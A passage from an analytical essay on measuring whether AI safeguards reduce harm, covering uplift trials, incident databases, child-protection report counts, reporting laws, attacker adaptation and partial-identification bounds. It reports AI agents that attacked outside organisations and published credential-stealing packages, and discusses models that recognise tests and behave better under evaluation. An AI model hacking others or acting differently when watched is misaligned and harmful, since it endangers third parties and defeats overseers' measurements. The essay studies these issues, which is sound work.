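where N is the number of people who try, a is the share who obtain the materials and equipment, b is the share of those who make the virus, and c is the share of those who release it successfully. The trial provides evidence about b, and only for one type of person. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project. They were also novices, and METR notes that trials with teams of experts, who might design new weapons, would be much harder to run. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against treating one study as evidence about the effects of AI in general. A safeguard that halved b would halve the number of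 attacks only if N, a and c stayed the same, and no uplift trial can show whether they would.

Researchers have used forecasts to bridge this gap. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, and the middle half ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. When the researchers asked them to imagine a new laboratory trial in which AI made success five times as likely, the median rose to 0.7 percent.

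So the forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk of an outbreak. Before they knew the results of the 2025 trial, they overestimated how well people with AI would do in the laboratory. Their median forecast was a success rate of 27 percent, about five times the actual rate. Their forecasts about outbreaks would be much harder to check. Distinguishing a rate of 0.3 percent a year from 0.7 percent, with the same power as before, would take about 4,700 years of observation at each rate.

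## Do incident records measure harm?

Scams, deepfakes and car crashes involving AI happen often enough to count, unlike catastrophes, and several organisations keep records of them. These records include only the events that somebody noticed, connected to AI and reported. The number of recorded incidents can therefore rise while harm falls, and a drop after a safeguard is introduced does not necessarily mean that the safeguard worked.

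### Three reasons a count changes

The number of events in a record is

recorded events = uses × harmful events per use × recording rate,

where the recording rate is the share of harmful events that enters the record. Suppose a developer introduces a safeguard, and the numbers for the years before and after it are as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 2 million |
| Harmful events per million uses | 100 | 25 |
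| Harmful events | 100 | 50 |
| Recording rate | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded events | 10 | 15 |

The risk of each use fell by three-quarters, but total harm fell by only half because people used the system twice as much. The number of recorded incidents grew by half because journalists took more interest. Anyone who saw only the last row would think the safeguard had failed.

Dividing the count by the amount of use, called the exposure denominator, helps a little. Recorded events fall from 10 to 7.5 per million uses. That change is in the right direction, but it is only 25 percent because the change in the recording rate hides the rest of the fall. A bigger database would not fix this. If the analyst knows only that the recording rate was between 5 and 20 percent before and between 10 and 40 percent after, harmful events could have fallen from 200 to 38 or risen from 50 to 150.

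Good denominators are also hard to find for chatbots. Every mile that a car drives carries some risk of a collision, but most requests to a chatbot carry no risk of fraud. If a million students start using it for homework, frauds per request will fall even if the number of frauds stays the same. A safeguard can also inflate the denominator. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters send one request each and commit ten frauds in total. A new filter makes each of them rephrase the request twice, so they send 3,000 requests and still commit ten frauds. Frauds per thousand requests fall from 10 to 3.3, and the filter seems to have prevented two-thirds of the frauds.

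### Safeguards that find more harm

Some safeguards change the recording rate themselves. Account monitoring works by finding misuse, so the developer learns about more of it once monitoring starts.

A randomised trial would not remove the bias that arises when a safeguard also changes how many incidents are detected. Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 accounts chosen at random and leaves another 10,000 unmonitored. Monitoring halves misuse, from 40 incidents to 20, and detects 60 percent of the remaining incidents. In the unmonitored group, the developer learns of only 10 percent, mostly from complaints. It therefore records 12 incidents in the monitored group and four in the other, so monitoring appears to have tripled misuse. Randomisation makes the two groups similar at the start, but the developer still detects a larger share of misuse in the monitored group. It would need a measure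 of harm that doesn't depend on its own monitoring, such as victims' reports to their banks.

The bias can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If misuse moves to an open-weight model, or users learn to disguise it, the number of recorded incidents falls by more than the harm does.

### Press reports and compulsory reports

Researchers can rarely check what share of events gets recorded, because that requires a complete list of events to compare with the record. Self-driving cars in California are an exception. Companies that test them there must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage and volunteers.

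Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database listed at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, so variation in one accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

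The researchers also borrowed an idea from epidemiology and assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated". The two records agreed on the phase in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Changes in the recording rate are only one reason for such poor agreement. The database covers incidents outside California and includes some that are not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Small numbers also weaken a correlation. Suppose there were nine collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and the press covered a random 7 percent of them. The correlation between all collisions and those covered would be only about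 0.4, even with a constant recording rate. The paper also has an error in its dates, since it counts 85 months in a period that contains 74.

The clearest example in the study is the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars reportedly dragged a pedestrian. In the DMV's records, Cruise's collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the press-based record, measured risk rose by 0.37 standard deviations because the suspension attracted so much coverage. Even the DMV's figures don't show that Cruise's cars became safer, since collisions fell because the cars had stopped driving.

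Abraham and colleagues could calculate incidents per mile for December 2020 to November 2024. The database had 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The monthly count was flat while the rate per mile declined, so they conclude that growth in driving explains the number of incidents, rather than rising danger. They may be right, but the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.274), and some of the incidents happened outside California, while the DMV counts only miles driven in the state.

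### Testing interventions with press reports

Abraham and colleagues also used the database to look for the effects of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions, on self-driving incidents. They compared the six months before each event with the six months after. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the changes was significant. Of the eight events they expected to reduce risk, three preceded a fall and four preceded a rise.

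This is not evidence that regulation fails, because the database averages only about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month. Each six-month window therefore contains three or four, far too few to detect even a halving. Abraham and colleagues also suggest that companies respond to accidents so fast that the window after an accident includes the response. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and Uber suspended testing the same month. The study lists these as separate events and finds the same fall of 0.68 standard deviations after each, so an analyst could credit the improvement to the death as easily as to the suspension.

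For deepfakes, the researchers had 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the "stars" (a kind of bookmark) that GitHub users had given eight deepfake programs. They also adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake". They then compared the three months before and after each of 22 policies. After TikTok updated its policies in August 2020, the adjusted risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002), one of the few significant changes. They conclude that early action by platforms worked and that later international frameworks did not.

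The TikTok result is weak evidence for this. The database had only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in that period, so a three-month window would contain about one, and a single news story could make a large difference. Also, when the researchers divided the whole record into periods of higher and lower risk, a low-risk period began in July 2020, before the policy, and in one version they labelled it "COVID-era suppression". The raw count was slightly higher in that low-risk period than before it, so risk fell only relative to what their model predicted from stars and searches.

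The same test found that risk rose by 1.77 standard deviations after December 2019, when Facebook launched a competition to build deepfake detectors (p = 0.006). Few people would conclude that the competition caused more deepfake harm. If chance or press attention can produce a rise that large, either could also produce TikTok's fall.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparisons show only associations in time. They also found that the database barely tracked compulsory reports where they could compare the two, and that it moved in the wrong direction when Cruise stopped driving. They had no compulsory reports on deepfakes for comparison. They recommend that experts use their knowledge of the technology to interpret such records. This seems sensible for spotting a new type of harm, but experts can't observe what would have happened without TikTok's policy either.

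### How much did AI contribute?

An AI incident is recorded only if somebody establishes that AI was involved. This is fairly easy when a developer's own agents carry out an attack, because the developer can read their logs. When the attacker is a person, the police may find chatbot conversations on the suspect's phone, or a developer may find the suspect's account. An attacker who ran an open-weight model and then deleted it may leave no such evidence. Investigators often can't tell from the result of the crime whether AI was used, since a fraudster can write a convincing email without it.

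Proof that an attacker used AI does not show how much the AI contributed. Suppose AI raises the share of attackers who succeed from 5 to 20 percent and never causes anyone to fail. If 100 attackers use it, 20 succeed, of whom five would have succeeded anyway. A record of AI-assisted attacks would contain all 20, and the attackers' conversations with the AI might look much the same in every case. Interviews with the attackers might help, but some would have a reason to blame the chatbot.

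Records of AI-assisted attacks will become a worse measure of the harm AI causes as AI use becomes more common. Once every attacker uses a chatbot for something, even just to translate a message, every attack will be AI-assisted. The number of recorded attacks could then grow for years without AI making anyone more dangerous.

### The surge in child-protection reports

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation through its CyberTipline. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. For months, many people took these figures to show a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

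Most of the increase came from Amazon AI Services searching its training data for abuse images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports to this search. Amazon's reports contained no information that police could use to find an offender or a victim.

Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for different reasons. In the first half of 2025, Amazon ticked it on 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports NCMEC received. The *New York Times* published the total under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. In January 2026, Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had matched files against a database of known images of real victims. It had deliberately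 set a loose threshold for a match, so many of the reported files were probably not abuse images.

Amazon was removing these images to keep its models from learning from them, so a safeguard produced about three-quarters of the increase in a count that people were using to measure harm from AI. Other companies also search their training data, but The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes an NCMEC official who said they had made only "a handful of reports". NCMEC's later breakdown lists more than 12,000 reports from them, still about 1 percent of Amazon's number.

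The full-year figures make it harder to maintain Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. Without Amazon's reports, at least 330,000 remain for 2025, about five times the 2024 total from all companies. In more than 182,000 of them, offenders possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. In another 133,000 reports, NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played. Some of the growth since 2024 may come from companies looking harder, but at least some of it is probably real.

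Companies also miss a lot of AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled about 11,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. If companies learned to label as well as NCMEC's staff do, their count could rise about fourteenfold with no change in what offenders do.

A change in the law can have a similar effect. Reports of child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline rose by 323 percent in 2025, after a 2024 law required companies to report it. NCMEC says it is beginning to see a more realistic picture of a crime that was already widespread. If trafficking did not change, the law roughly quadrupled the recording rate. A platform that introduced a safeguard against trafficking in the same year could have halved trafficking and still seen its reports double.

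### What developers have to report

Compulsory reporting gave California a much better record of collisions than press coverage did, so similar requirements might produce a better record of incidents involving AI models. But the requirements now in force leave out much of what happened in 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

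- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A cyberattack that damages nothing physical may not qualify as a reportable incident. The European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind courts or companies. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty covers models that a developer uses only internally.

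California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Loss of control over a model, or theft of its parameters, counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

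New York has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as similar to California's. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

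OpenAI reported its agents' July attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office and disclosed it publicly. California said the attack fell below SB 53's threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In May, OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI says OpenAI did not report this incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Anthropic announced in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), but a public announcement does not put an incident into an official record.

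The recording rate therefore depends partly on how each developer's lawyers read a definition and on how hard the developer looks for problems. SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. Even a complete set of incident reports would not give an incident rate, because the reports will not show how many tasks AI agents carry out. A report has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. For self-driving cars, by contrast, California knows how many miles they drive on its roads.

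A broader definition would capture more incidents but make the counts hard to compare with those from earlier years. State officials proposed expanding California's reporting duty in November 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Suppose the legislature agrees, and developers then improve their safeguards so much that their agents break into only two organisations the following year. The state's count of such break-ins could still rise from zero to two, because earlier break-ins did not have to be reported.

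## How long does a measured effect last once adversaries adapt?

With complete records and a good control group, researchers could measure how much harm a safeguard prevented last spring. But that result would describe attackers who had only just encountered the safeguard. By autumn, many of them will know what it blocks, and some will have changed their methods or given up. A correct measurement can therefore go out of date even if the safeguard stays the same.

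### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to predict what new government policies would do. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that these predictions were invalid even when the models fitted past data well. The models described how people spend, invest and set prices. People base those decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the relationships the prediction relies on.

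One of his examples was inflation. Output tended to be higher when prices were rising faster, and some economists concluded that a government could raise output permanently by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's simple model,

output = normal output + a × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Sellers produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because they partly mistake the general rise for higher demand for their own goods. While people expect inflation of 2 percent, the data show a reliable trade-off between inflation and output, with slope *a*. If the government then raises inflation to 5 percent permanently, people come to expect 5 percent, the gap between actual and expected inflation returns to zero, and output goes back to normal. Economists could therefore estimate the slope perfectly and still be wrong about the policy's effect.

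Lucas wrote the general problem as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government and other outside forces do, and ε is chance. λ describes the rule that policy follows, and θ describes how people behave. The standard method estimated θ under one rule and kept it fixed when predicting the effects of another.

In the AI case, λ is the safeguard and θ covers who attempts misuse, how they do it and how long they persist. A block rate, the share of dangerous requests that a filter stops, depends on both. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month, 900 from curious people and 100 from skilled criminals who cause all the harm. At launch it blocks 90 percent of each group's requests. Six months later, updates have raised the rate for curious people to 95 percent, but the criminals have learned to avoid the filter and it blocks only 20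 percent of their requests. The overall block rate has fallen only from 90 to 87.5 percent, while the rate for the requests that cause harm has fallen from 90 to 20 percent.

Lucas accepted that economists could forecast the next few quarters well by constantly refitting their models. Similarly, last month's block rate may be a good guide to next month's. But Lucas warned that some policies change behaviour immediately. For example, people who know that an income tax surcharge is temporary will spend a larger share of their remaining income.

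The critique allows for some effects to last. In the inflation model, the effect comes entirely from surprise, but a good lock still stops a burglar who knows about it. A safeguard's effect at launch may combine a part that depends on surprise with a part that doesn't, and one measurement can't separate them.

### Four ways attackers respond

Attackers may change their method. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses with scarce resources. He expects them to switch to a similar type of attack if one type becomes more expensive.

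Attackers of AI models have many methods to choose from. Bengio and colleagues describe a study that invited the public to try prompt injection and collected over 60,000 successful attacks. They also cite some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Developers report falling success rates for prompt injection, based on tests done shortly after each model's release. These results suggest that newer models start out better protected, but the tests don't measure how quickly that protection wears off.

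There is little direct evidence on that second question, even in fields with good public records. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on the use of AI to write and judge scientific papers. They conclude that a one-off test of an AI reviewer can overestimate its reliability, because authors can later query it and adapt their papers to it. They found good evidence of authors manipulating AI reviewers and of journals and conferences responding with new rules, but much less on what authors did after the rules came in.

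The less able attackers may also drop out, which leaves an unrepresentative group. Imagine a filter that blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests from amateurs and 50 percent of those from professionals. At launch, amateurs send 80 of every 100 dangerous requests, so the filter blocks 86 percent. The amateurs then give up, and the block rate falls to 50 percent. Nobody has found a new way around the filter, and driving off the amateurs was one of its benefits, but an analyst might conclude that it has stopped working. A trial of a second safeguard at that point would measure its effect on professionals only. If the developer removed the filter because the second safeguard seemed sufficient, the amateurs might return, and the trial would not have measured the second safeguard's effect on them.

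Other attackers act before an announced restriction starts. Suppose there are 100 attacks a month and a developer announces a safeguard for 1 July. Attackers move 20 attacks from July to June, so there are 120 in June, 80 in July and 100 in August. Comparing June with July would show a fall of a third, and the August figure would suggest that the effect had quickly worn off, even though the safeguard had no effect in either month.

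Keeping the safeguard secret until it starts would avoid this rush but make attackers' responses harder to predict. Lucas thought that people's responses to a policy become predictable only when they understand it, and he advised governments that want to forecast those responses to explain their policies to citizens. If people have to discover a policy gradually, economists cannot forecast how their behaviour will change. A developer can hardly explain its filter in detail to attackers, so it should expect their responses to be less predictable.

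Finally, some people never try, so they leave no requests in the developer's logs, like the 400 people whom the ablation test missed. Deterrence depends partly on what people believe about a safeguard. A mediocre filter that people think is strong could deter more of them than an excellent one that nobody has heard of. The effect may grow as news of arrests or closed accounts spreads, or shrink as people hear of others getting through. A published study could also reduce deterrence if it showed that the filter was weaker than people had thought.

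### An effect that halves every three months

To see how much the timing of a study can matter, take a safeguard that prevents 80 percent of harm at launch and loses half its effect every three months. These numbers are invented. After t months it prevents 80 × 2^(−t/3) percent of harm, which is 40 percent after three months, 20 percent after six and 5 percent after a year. The average over the first year is

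80 × (3 / ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻⁴) / 12 = 27 percent.

A study done at launch would therefore overstate the first year's effect threefold. If 100 equally harmful attacks a month would occur without the safeguard, the developer would expect to prevent 960 in the year but would prevent only about 325. Extending the study to the full first month would barely help, because the average effect over that month is still 71 percent.

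A launch study can also make the less effective safeguard look better. A safeguard that prevents 50 percent of harm and never weakens would prevent 600 attacks in the year, nearly twice as many as the one that weakens, but it would look much worse in the first month.

If the developer updated the first safeguard every three months, and each update restored the full 80 percent, the average would be 58 percent. The safeguard's value over the year would then depend as much on the updates as on the original design.

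A second measurement would help, but not enough to determine the average effect over the year. Suppose a study finds an effect of 80 percent at launch and another finds 40 percent three months later. If the effect is halving every three months, it will average about 27 percent over the year and end at 5 percent. If it is instead dropping quickly towards a floor of 35 percent, because some attackers never learn to get past the safeguard, it will average about 40 percent and end at 35 percent. Researchers would have to keep measuring to find out which is happening.

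### Metal detectors and hijackings

Airport security is one of the best-studied safeguards against people who adapt. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors and inspecting their hand luggage in early 1973, after years of frequent hijackings.

In *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (1978), the economist William Landes tried to estimate how many hijackings new security measures, including airport screening, had prevented. According to *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), he fitted a statistical model to data up to the end of 1972, then used it to forecast hijackings from 1973 to 1976 as if airports had not introduced screening and hijackers' chance of being caught had stayed at its 1972 level. He forecast 41 to 67 more hijackings than the 11 that occurred. If that is right, the new measures prevented about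 79 to 86 percent of hijackings for four years.

The Lucas critique weakens this estimate less than one might expect, because Landes used data from the old policy to predict what would have happened had it continued, and so did not need to assume that hijackers would behave the same way under a new one. His estimate does assume that nothing else important changed. But he reports that hijackers' sentences averaged almost 30 years from 1972 to 1974, and the prospect of such a sentence may have deterred some people.

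Hijackings also came in waves. Dugan and colleagues cite research on American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, in which each successful hijacking by someone who wanted transport led to 0.75 further attempts on average, half of them within about 60 days. Each successful hijacking for ransom led to two. A wave might have ended by itself in 1973. But a safeguard that stops one success also stops its imitators, so its effect could grow over time. If all the further attempts after a transport hijacking succeeded and inspired others at the same rate, stopping one hijacking would eventually prevent four in total, since 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4.

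#### Who stopped hijacking

Dugan and colleagues had records of 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world between 1931 and 2003, with especially complete information on 828 of those before 1986. They used survival analysis to study the time between one attempt and the next, which a successful deterrent should lengthen. They found that attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and posted police at passenger checkpoints, and that fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime.

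However, the measures they studied significantly reduced hijackings only by people who were not terrorists. This fits the idea that attackers with weaker motives drop out first. The average effect was therefore a poor guide to the effect on the most dangerous group. The same might be true of an AI safeguard that mainly discourages amateurs.

Adversaries can also change their aims, so that the original measure of success no longer makes sense. Dugan and colleagues used the American aviation regulator's definition of a successful hijacking, under which the hijackings of 11 September 2001 were failures. It requires that the hijackers take control of the plane, reach their destination and are not immediately killed or arrested.

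#### What terrorists did instead

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for changes in other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and studied six policies. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of each kind of attack from recent numbers of every kind. They combined it with intervention analysis, which adds a variable for each policy. With only one kind of attack, the model might be

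yₜ = a yₜ₋₁ + cPₜ + eₜ,

where y is the number of attacks in a quarter, e is chance, and P is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards. The immediate effect is c. If a is between 0 and 1, the effect builds up to c / (1 − a), because fewer attacks in one quarter lead to fewer in the next. With c at −4 and a at 0.5, the policy prevents four attacks in the first quarter, six in the second, seven in the third and eventually eight. To represent a policy whose effect fades, an analyst can set P to 1 for one quarter only.

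Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, including kidnappings. Fortifying American embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. President Reagan's "get tough" policy, which included two laws in 1984 and a raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had earlier compared four policies and judged metal detectors the most successful.

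CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports* summarises a review that pooled five studies. Airport security was associated with about six fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per time period. The combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they are far from five independent tests.

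Metal detectors still had some benefit. The review counts attacks, and an attack on a full aircraft may endanger many more people than the assassination of one official. Substitution also requires a suitable alternative. A terrorist group that wants publicity can kidnap a diplomat instead of hijacking a plane, but kidnapping doesn't help someone who wants a flight to Cuba. That could explain why screening's effect on ordinary hijackers lasted for years while terrorists turned to other targets.

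### Police action against denial-of-service sellers

Research on cybercrime provides better evidence about how long effects last. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until nobody else can use it. Websites known as booters sell these attacks to customers with no technical skill, often for a few tens of dollars a month.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) estimates how far the number of attacks fell below its expected level, and for how many weeks, after police acted against the booters selling them. It uses five years of data from decoy servers that attackers tried to use in their attacks, along with totals that the booters themselves published. The estimates come from a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

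Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter (a service that sells denial-of-service attacks) reduced attacks only briefly. Broader action worked for longer. When the website HackForums closed its section for selling these services, attacks worldwide stayed lower for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined closures with arrests, reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. If the effect had ended after ten weeks, the average reduction over a year would have been about 6 percent.

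*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) studies a larger international operation that began in December 2022. The first wave of closures reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but the effect lasted six weeks at most, so the reduction over a full year was less than 5 percent. More than half of the closed booters returned, typically within a day, although their new sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. After a second wave of closures in 2023, all the booters returned, typically within two days, and attacks hardly changed. A prediction based on the first wave would have greatly overestimated the effect of the second, as Lucas would have expected.

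### What made these effects measurable

In all these studies, the events were frequent enough to analyse, and records of them began years before the intervention. Hijackings are also hard to hide. The decoy servers were especially useful because they recorded attacks regardless of which booter had sold them, so customers who switched sellers stayed in the data. By contrast, an AI developer's logs don't show what an attacker does after moving to another model. Enders and Sandler could detect substitution because their data included kidnappings and assassinations as well as hijackings. An equivalent study of AI-assisted fraud would need a record of victims' losses from every type of fraud, including fraud committed without AI.

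The researchers also benefited from studying interventions that had clear dates and changed little, such as the metal detectors that airports used for decades. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable's cybersecurity safeguards too quickly for anyone to observe how long the first version's effect would have lasted. Frequent updates probably improve security, but with them researchers can usually measure only the combined effect of attackers' adaptation and the developer's response.

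Even these studies could not observe deterrence directly. Landes inferred it from a forecast, and Collier's and Vu's teams inferred it from a fall below the expected number of attacks. An AI developer could try the same approach for common kinds of misuse, but it would need a stable record of misuse from before the safeguard, which does not exist for a new model.

### Models that recognise tests

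Some safeguards are meant to control what an AI system does by itself, and in those cases the system itself may adapt. If it can recognise a test, as the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found models increasingly can, it may behave better there than in real use. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues had already raised the possibility that safeguards developed in training may not carry over to the more varied settings in which autonomous models work. Suppose a trained model refuses 95 percent of harmful tasks when it recognises a test and 70 percent when it does not. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the developer will measure a refusal rate of 90 percent (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70). In real use the rate will be 70 percent, provided the model never mistakes real use for a test, so three times as many harmful tasks will get through as the developer expects. This measurement is wrong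 from the start, whereas a filter's measured effect becomes outdated gradually as attackers learn to avoid it, and repeating the same test would still give 90 percent.

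## What can be concluded with the evidence available now?

A researcher who cannot identify a safeguard's effect can often still rule out some values for it. The lowest and highest remaining values are called bounds. Manski recommends first calculating the bounds under very weak assumptions, then adding stronger assumptions to see how far each narrows the range. Readers can then accept the narrowest range whose assumptions they find believable.

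### Bounds on the attacks averted

In the example of the 100 attackers, model A's safeguard blocked 48 people, and A's records showed 4.8 fewer successful attacks. Suppose the developer knows both numbers but has no idea what the 48 did next. If they went on to complete S attacks by other means, the safeguard averted

4.8 − S.

If each person can carry out at most one attack, S is between 0 and 48, so the safeguard averted between −43.2 and 4.8 attacks. That is between −0.9 and 0.1 per blocked person, and this range would be the same if the developer had blocked a million people. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes worst-case bounds like these as often uninteresting in practice because they tend to include zero.

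| Assumptions | Fewest attacks averted | Most attacks averted |
|---|---|---|
| Each blocked person carries out at most one attack | −43.2 | 4.8 |
| Also, nobody does better elsewhere than with A | 0 | 4.8 |
| Also, at most half of them switch, and those who switch are no more skilled than the rest | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The true value was 2.8, which lies in all three ranges. Under the last set of assumptions, the developer can say the safeguard prevented some attacks, but not whether it prevented three or four.

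The last range depends on the condition about skill. In the earlier variation where the more skilled attackers persisted, half of the blocked people switched and the safeguard averted only 1.8 attacks, which is outside that range. If those who switched would have carried out all 4.8 attacks, the lower bound would return to zero. So even a perfectly accurate survey showing that half of blocked attackers give up would not, by itself, raise the lower bound.

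The lower bound can turn negative if the other model is more useful to attackers than A. This could happen if people had been using A out of habit and the block made them look for something better. If at most half of them switch, and those who do succeed at most 25 percent of the time, S could be as high as 6 and the range would be −1.2 to 4.8. The developer can't rule out that its safeguard increased attacks if the success rate with the other model could exceed 20 percent, twice the rate with A.

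The upper bound also depends on the assumption that the safeguard affected only those 48 people. It could have averted more than 4.8 if it deterred others from trying or if another developer copied it.

Manski calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. Combining evidence from several places can sometimes narrow a range with less loss of credibility. In Manski's example, three doctors' records put their patients' chance of survival at 40 to 70 percent, 20 to 60 percent, and at least 50 percent. If the chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must be between 50 and 60 percent. The first range contributes nothing to this result, although it is the narrowest. Three developers could likewise combine their evidence on how many blocked attackers switch, provided the developers attract similar attackers.

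Researchers who report only bounds may leave out useful findings. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two data sets can produce the same bounds even though only one contains clear evidence of an effect on some group. For example, two studies might both put a safeguard's overall effect between −1 and 5 attacks averted, even though one had convincing evidence that it stopped amateurs and the other had no clear evidence about any group. The article recommends reporting both the bounds on the overall effect and the effect on the group. Model A's developer could report 4.8 fewer attacks with A and between 0 and 4.8 fewer overall.

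Reporting only the first number would be worse. Manski criticises researchers who replace the effect that matters with one they can estimate, and compares them to the drunk who looks for his lost key under a lamppost because the light is better there.

### Three answers from the same data

*Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (Manski and Pepper, 2011) shows how much assumptions can matter with real data. It uses American homicide rates from 1975, when the death penalty was illegal nationwide, and 1977, when 32 states with 70 percent of the population had legalised it.

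| Homicides per 100,000 people | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| States that legalised the death penalty | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| States that did not | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Comparing the first group before and after gives a fall of 0.6. Comparing the two groups in 1977 gives a rise of 2.8. A difference-in-differences estimate gives a rise of 0.5. Each estimate is correct under some assumption about what would have happened otherwise, and Manski and Pepper doubt that any of these assumptions is credible.

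They then assumed only that average homicide rates would have been between 0 and 35 under either policy, since no state's rate had gone above 32.8. From this they calculated that the effect of the death penalty in 1977 was between 19.8 fewer and 15.2 more homicides per 100,000 people. The national rate was 8.8, so this range is almost uninformative. Stronger assumptions narrowed the range, but some implied that the death penalty deters homicide and others that it increases homicide.

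For decades, economists published precise estimates of the death penalty's effect on homicides. Manski and Pepper recall a 1975 estimate that each execution might save about eight lives. They also cite a reanalysis of a later study, in which a seemingly trivial change to the statistical model changed the estimate from eighteen lives saved per execution to eighteen lives lost. If several analysts each published a single estimate of an AI safeguard's effect, readers would have the same difficulty choosing between them, and AI misuse is much harder to count than homicides.

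### From testers' hours to expected harm

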